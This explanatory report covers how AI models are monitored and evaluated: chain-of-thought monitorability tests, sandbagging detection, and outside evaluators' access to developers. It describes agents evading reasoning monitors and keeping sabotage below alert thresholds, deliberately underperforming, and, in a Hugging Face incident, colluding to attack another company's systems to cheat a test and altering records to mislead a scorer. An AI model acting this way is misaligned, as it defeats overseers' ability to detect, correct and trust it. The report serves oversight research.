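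OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies these tests to GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model when released in September 2026. The score, called g-mean², is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of problem cases and clears 80% of harmless cases would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything would score zero because it would clear no harmless cases.

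OpenAI got the same general result as Guan and colleagues. Monitors that could read the chain of thought, alone or with everything else, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. They also tended to do better when the chain of thought was longer. OpenAI used the same AI model as the monitor each time, so differences in skill cannot explain the result the way they could in a game between human teams.

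The chain of thought can still mislead a monitor that sees nothing else. In one test, a monitor had to judge whether an agent had permission for an action. The agent sometimes relied on approval the user gave in a later message, which the monitor could not see.

### When the reasoning reveals less

A reviewer with access to a model's entire chain of thought may still learn less from it than from an earlier model's. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows but does not disappear when the two models' chains of thought are similar in length. On some health questions, a hint influenced Astra's answer, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

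Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra mentioned the hint more often in its final answers. But in a test where both models secretly passed on confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid the figures less skilfully. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang investigated a possible technical cause in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). A looped model passes its calculations through the same layers several times before producing each token, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. Some commentators suspect that Astra works this way, but this is speculation.

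Researchers gave small open models a hint and measured whether a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had used it. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, the hint accounts for at least half of the correct answers given with it. A monitor that attributes 30% of those answers to the hint would score 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. When the researchers told one looped model to conceal the hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight cut the score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. Extra loops made little difference on five of the eight tasks. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth, so the looped design alone probably does not explain a decline like Astra's.

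OpenAI also tested how well monitors work when a model has a reason to hide its actions. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, that monitor's detection rate fell substantially. A monitor with access to everything still caught every attack.

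In another test, OpenAI instructed the model to commit sabotage while working on a copy of the company's own software. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors with access only to its reasoning, but monitors with access to its actions did significantly better. A highly sensitive monitor with access to the full record missed almost no sabotage. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system did less well. It immediately notifies the security team only of its highest-ranked alerts, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank. A monitor can therefore detect a problem without the people who could intervene learning of it in time.

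Sandbagging was harder to detect, even with the full record. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought recognised fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's everyday system, which could read the full record but was not specialised for sandbagging, caught almost none from either model. An attack on a server involves visible steps, but a wrong multiple-choice answer may look the same whether the model was hiding its knowledge or had none.

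When OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematical problems during other work, a monitor with the full record always detected it. OpenAI concludes that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The range of such tasks may be growing, however. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, without any chain of thought, Astra had a 50% chance of solving competition problems with a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

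Most of the evidence about evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade. These tests measure what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, but still concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes, a white-box method, with monitors that read text. For one AI agent, the text monitor flagged 42% of the problem cases and the probe flagged 73%. For another, the text monitor flagged 76% and the probe 92%. In at least one of the paper's set-ups, the text monitor had no access to the agent's reasoning, which may explain part of the probe's advantage. Still, these results are more favourable to white-box access than those from AuditBench, perhaps because a probe gives a score for a specific problem and leaves the reviewer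 much less to interpret.

### Matching access to the problem

The experiments suggest that reviewers should choose access according to where a problem is likely to leave evidence. Varied prompts and control over the raw input often worked at least as well as white-box tools for finding habits that appear in ordinary answers. Monitors needed to see an agent's actions as well as its reasoning to catch sabotage. Retraining gave the clearest evidence of hidden ability, although it also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding any. None of these experiments randomly assigned human reviewers to different levels of access, so the size of the effect on reviewers remains unknown.

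Reviewers also need time to gather evidence with the access they have. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, and still left important tests undone. It could also prepare its methods before the timed work began. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 practice models whose faults they knew, and the output of some white-box tools needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use it. A reviewer who receives a model's weights on the first day of a short evaluation may have to do much of this preparation before starting the review.

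In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one correct example restored the full ability of both sandbaggers on the tests where they had underperformed, even though the blue team could not reliably tell them from innocent models. They suggest that an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to prove that it was sandbagging. The evaluator would still need permission to retrain the model and a correct answer to train it on. They warn that the method may work less well on a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals than on one that the red team had locked with a password.

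## The terms on which outside evaluators work

Outside evaluators usually agree on the terms of their work with the developer in advance. In 2026, several evaluators described their terms, so readers can see how particular terms affected their conclusions.

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, took part in three of these assessments. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the company's security and monitoring.

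In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

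Over roughly the same weeks, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Scope

OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

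OpenAI explained both dates. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but METR could not check the start date because it was itself out of scope.

Important events fell outside this period. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could reconstruct the attack, but the terms did not let them investigate whether it was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The terms also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how good its planned fixes were.

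The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recently argued for broader access, which would let outside experts run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data. Without that access, investigators may establish what the agents did but not which part of the training to change.

### Time

The Hugging Face investigators originally had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and later to give them a more complete set. They worked from about 285 transcripts on the first two visits and received 1,196 on the third, some of which they already had.

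Both extra visits led METR to expand and revise its findings significantly. For example, the investigators had assumed that a word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. If the work had ended on schedule, the published account would have relied on roughly a fifth of the transcripts.

Even six days is less than a third of the 20 business days that the EU code treats as appropriate for most model evaluations, although investigating an incident is a different kind of work.

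A developer can also change a system after the evaluator has tested it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting round the model's safeguards across many requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards. Its finding therefore applied to an earlier version, and anyone who wanted to know about the released one had to rely on OpenAI.

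Similarly, OpenAI told METR and Redwood after the monitoring pilot that it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported on the pilot.

### Models

Companies often use a model internally before the public can, so an evaluator who tests only released models may miss the most capable ones. The participants in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. METR could therefore test these models directly rather than infer their abilities from public versions.

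The Hugging Face investigators could not query the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

Denying the investigators access to a model that had just attacked another company was an understandable precaution, but it ruled out some informative experiments. Many of the agents were working on tasks that, by mistake, had no permitted solution. With access, the investigators could have given the model solvable tasks and seen whether it still misbehaved.

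Without these experiments, METR relied heavily on what the agents had written at the time. According to their chains of thought, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test. This is good evidence that the agents did not attack Hugging Face by accident, but weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour, because a chain of thought can omit part of the explanation.

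### Records

OpenAI chose most of the early transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation by searching for signs of the break-in. That method could have missed agents that helped with the planning but left none of those signs. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board.

METR could then estimate its own coverage. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, it concluded that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so it estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could make this check only because it could compare the messages with the transcripts. An evaluator with only the transcripts would have had no obvious way to tell how many were missing.

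In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had altered entries so that the record did not match what they had done. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the test's automatic scorer and were not thinking about human investigators.

The false entries METR found were all small experiments and easy to recognise. It looked for more serious tampering and found none, but could not rule it out, since successful tampering would be hard to see. It also could not rule out tampering with the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board's contents by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much.

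### Reading the records with AI agents

The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, a person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 36 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it contained errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively.

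GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that METR staff would have detected a lie. Using a model from another developer would have avoided this conflict, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to that model.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes him to argue that the study was incomplete. METR responds that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. The additional transcripts increased coverage, but the investigators had to read them in a way that probably lowered the detection rate.

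These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The finding that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack rests on tens of thousands of messages and the matching transcripts, so a few false entries or misreadings would change little. Accounts of how individual agents reasoned are less reliable because they often depend on summaries that the investigators could not fully check. METR calls its answers preliminary and says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

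### Staff and equipment

The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The message store held about 20 million entries, and METR had received the 1.2 million that carried the agents' usual label for messages. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate communication. Without that help, they would have had to trust that OpenAI had given them the right entries.

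The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They also depended on OpenAI's service to run their AI agents. The service's filters against hacking at first interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI gave them a version without the filters. Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the amount of text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of the service, worth about $400,000.

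In the monitoring pilot, the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but evaluators can work on the data only while they are in the building. Escorts may also make employees less willing to speak frankly. The evaluators nevertheless described their access as deep.

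### Redaction and publication

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how the main model was trained and used.

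The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can't see what was removed, but they have METR's judgement of whether it matters.

In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and The Straits Times reports that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary omitted something important. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

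The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details were left out without any note.

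A company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies joined and one left after reading an alarming private report. The public report would then have covered only the other four, making the industry look safer than it was. Perhaps no company did this, but readers would not have known whether one had.

METR stands by its conclusions, but describes how its need for good relations with AI companies affected its judgement. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

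These choices may not have changed the main finding, but they all tended to spare companies embarrassment. The absence of criticism of a particular company is therefore not strong evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

The Hugging Face investigators reported a similar pressure. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents, and METR says this concern influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their conclusions.

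### The September pledges and the talks that followed

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much better terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer's premises or systems for a period. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access".

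Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Its four safety measures include independent evaluation, but it does not specify how companies should arrange this. Evaluators published their minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed, Reuters reported. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

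The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take confidential information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring them from working at another AI company at the same time.

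A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, OpenAI removed information about the training of the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that training may help explain why the agents behaved as they did. Whether or not such secrecy is justified, it limits what an evaluator can show readers.

Both companies gave a different account of their position. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted only confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of OpenAI's own monitoring pilot had been stricter.

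### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded assessor. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, because an assessor with other business could lose more than one contract by publishing an unwelcome finding.

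In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

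So far, METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three levels of outside assessment. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without permission.

Even with employee-level access, independent researchers may leave much of Anthropic's work unexamined. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that the six researchers could spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. They also have to design and run their own tests. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement and hopes other companies will adopt it.

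### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes or summarises posts by Korbak and Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

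OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. It did not specify what that breach was. It denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

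Neither account gives outsiders enough evidence to decide who is right. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make employees more cautious with evaluators, particularly if they do not know what the three did wrong. The researchers said they feared this was already happening, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### OpenAI's November agreements

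On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not produce it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

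METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internals, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them. This looks to thezvi more like contract work than independent assessment.

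The table compares these agreements with the earlier assessments and with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessment | Scope and time | Models, records, staff and equipment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Risks from internal agents at four companies; 16 February to 16 March | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; confidential information | No company veto; companies could redact or leave silently |
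| Hugging Face investigation | Seven questions; six days over three visits | No queries to the main model; about 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers | OpenAI could redact; METR could say whether this mattered |
| Monitoring pilot | OpenAI's monitoring system; 21 July to 11 August | Code, documents and some staff; escorts and OpenAI devices | Broad summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
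| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Tools similar to those of internal risk teams; open contact with staff; company laptops | No company veto; redaction only in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; four months | Selected models, code and training data; authorised staff | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |
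| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests and documents; OpenAI devices | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
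| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI, with some publication |

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems that nobody thought to mention. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

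Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company often approves the members of the assessment teams and decides which staff they can speak to. It compares the agreements with an October proposal in which METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than that proposal.

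OpenAI replies that there are no established standards for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says it has tried to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI argues in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that access to resources such as source code and training data will help assessors find failures it had not anticipated.

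The assessors do not claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considers access equal to an employee's necessary for a truly independent assessment. It wants that access to include records that would be useful if a developer tried to hide something unfavourable.

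UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed models and periods, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. These limits matter more for some of Apollo's claims than for others. Apollo would need good coverage of internal use to support the claim that models have not attempted subversion there, though a single clear case would disprove it.

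Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo could therefore use an employee's warning to decide what to investigate, but the warning might never appear in its report.

Transluce has some protection against unhelpful restrictions. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it plans to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

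The agreement, however, prevents Transluce from publishing what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

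## What reviewers do when they cannot inspect a system

Reviewers who lack evidence usually still have to report something. An outside evaluator may face a release date, and a security team may have colleagues waiting to use the software.

Reviewers who cannot inspect a system can approve it, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or state that no conclusion is possible. A condition might keep the system away from medical records or require the supplier to fix something by a certain date. A refusal can mean that the reviewer found a fault or that the supplier did not give enough evidence to rule one out. It helps to say which, because a supplier has to repair a fault but can respond to a lack of evidence by supplying it, as Anthropic later did with session records for Claude Cowork.

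A statement that no conclusion is possible describes the evidence. Someone still has to decide whether to use the system.

### How financial auditors separate faults from missing evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for this situation. An auditor examines whether a company's financial statements are free from material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter to readers. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, from the international auditing standards board (IAASB), gives two grounds for departing from a clean opinion. Either the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the statements contain a material misstatement, or cannot get enough to conclude that they don't. Ireland's current edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, keeps both grounds.

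The auditor then judges whether the effects are "pervasive", meaning that they go beyond particular items in the accounts, affect items that could make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or involve disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all.

| What the auditor has | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
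| Too little evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company claims that most of its wealth is goods in a warehouse. If the auditor counts the goods and finds half of them missing, the auditor issues an adverse opinion, meaning that the company's financial statements do not present its finances fairly. If the company keeps the warehouse locked and the auditor has no other way to check, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion, declining to give an opinion on the statements.

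If the locked warehouse holds only a modest part of the company's assets, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the financial statements are fair "except for the possible effects of" the unchecked stock. If the auditor had found a fault, the wording would be "except for the effects of", so readers can tell from the word "possible" that the auditor was unable to check the stock. The standard rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough.

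When auditors cannot obtain evidence, they call it a scope limitation. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a fire destroys the records or the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. Management can also impose a limitation, for instance by forbidding the auditor to ask outsiders to confirm an account balance. A blocked procedure does not count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way.

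When management imposes a serious limitation after the work has begun, the auditor must ask management to remove it. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee management, such as the board, and looks for alternative procedures. If these fail and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Some auditors of public bodies cannot withdraw because the law requires them to finish.

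The standard also notes that a limitation imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud. A refusal can therefore be evidence of a problem. In a hypothetical case where 10% of suppliers have a serious flaw, and 60% of those refuse access compared with 30% of the others, a refusal raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 18%. If suppliers without a flaw refused just as often, a refusal would not change the probability.

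Several of the rules keep readers from being reassured by an audit that reached no conclusion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the statements as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on individual accounts in the same report. The auditor must write that they were "engaged to audit" the statements, because they cannot claim to have audited them. They must still describe any other faults that would have changed the opinion.

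An AI evaluator could use most of this. Readers may come away too confident from a report that lists twenty passed tests and mentions near the end that the evaluator could not examine the model's behaviour as an agent. The idea of a pervasive effect is harder to apply to AI, because an auditor can compare the unchecked stock with the company's total assets, but nobody has a comparable total for the ways an AI model might behave.

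### When the risk is low enough to approve

A reviewer has to weigh their uncertainty against what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the system has a serious flaw, given everything the reviewer knows. Approving a sound system gains B, approving a flawed one loses L, and rejecting either one loses R.

Over many similar decisions, approval yields an average of (1 − p)B − pL, while refusal yields −R. Approval is the better choice when (1 − p)B − pL is greater than −R, which rearranges to:

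p < (B + R)/(B + L)

Suppose B is 1, L is 20 and R is 0. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. In the earlier invented example, the chance of a flaw after a clean report was 2.2% if the review finds 80% of flaws and 7.2% if it finds only 30%. The reviewer should therefore approve in the first case and refuse in the second.

If refusing means a loss of 2, the threshold rises to 3/21, or 14.3%, and both systems pass. At a risk of 7.2%, approval still loses about 0.5 on average, but that is less than the loss from refusing.

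The table uses the same numbers to show the value of better access. It gives the average result per system when 10% of systems are flawed and the reviewer always makes the better choice.

| Share of flaws the review finds | Refusing costs 0 | Refusing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.10 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.56 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

When refusing a system carries no loss, the weaker review is useless, because the reviewer would refuse every system with or without it. Raising the share of flaws found from 30% to 80% is then worth 0.50 per system. When refusing carries a loss of 2, the same improvement is worth 0.90, but the supplier has less reason to provide the access it requires, because the reviewer will approve a system with a clean report after either review.

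Conditions can make approval reasonable by reducing the possible loss, L. If an organisation keeps a system away from its most sensitive data, so that L falls from 20 to 10, the threshold when refusal does no harm rises to 9.1% and the 7.2% risk becomes acceptable. This assumes that the system remains just as useful and that somebody enforces the condition.

If the reviewer reaches no conclusion, p stays at its pre-review value of 10%. The decision-maker should then refuse when the threshold is 4.8% and approve when it is 14.3%, even though the review provided no evidence in either case.

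### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

The US government's security review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) shows how this can happen over several years. GCC High is a cloud service, not an AI system, and provides Office 365 services for some of the government's most sensitive information. The reviewers worked for FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks cloud products so that each agency does not have to repeat the full review. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

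GCC High had already passed two reviews when it reached FedRAMP in April 2020. Microsoft had paid an outside firm to assess it, as FedRAMP's rules required. The Justice Department had then evaluated the product itself and approved it for its staff.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. Without that information, they could not tell whether someone who intercepted the data could read it. Microsoft said that drawing the diagrams for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template, but former reviewers told ProPublica that the diagrams were never detailed enough and that the team "never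 got past Exchange".

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government, said that something was always missing from the diagrams "because there was no standard". Microsoft says that providers had to guess how much detail to include, and that it shared the information in other ways and provided comprehensive documentation throughout.

This explanation has some merit, since a reviewer who cannot say what would be sufficient can keep asking for more. But FedRAMP's template described the level of detail it expected, and former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such information. Two people involved in building cloud services for federal customers also told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products. If they are right, Microsoft may have been unable to produce the evidence even if it wanted to.

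The outside assessors may have had the same difficulty. A former reviewer said that Coalfire, the first firm Microsoft hired, and Kratos, its replacement, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such warnings in confidence because the companies they assessed were paying them. If the former reviewer is right, anyone who relied on the official assessment would not have known that the assessors lacked the information they needed.

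In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the talks with Microsoft. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted approval. A financial auditor in his position would probably have withdrawn too.

One reviewer told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns." The same reviewer said the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside a hidden part of the system. This suggests that the unexamined parts were more likely than usual to contain flaws, though it is not enough to calculate a probability.

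Microsoft objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the outside assessor, and the department's chief information officer supported him. He later told ProPublica that FedRAMP chooses which assessors to accredit, so it should raise any complaints about their work with the assessors themselves. Relying on the earlier reviews makes sense only if Microsoft gave those reviewers the information that FedRAMP could not get.

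A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine other evidence, much as an auditor seeks alternative procedures. It managed to review only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental issues with both detecting and fixing vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

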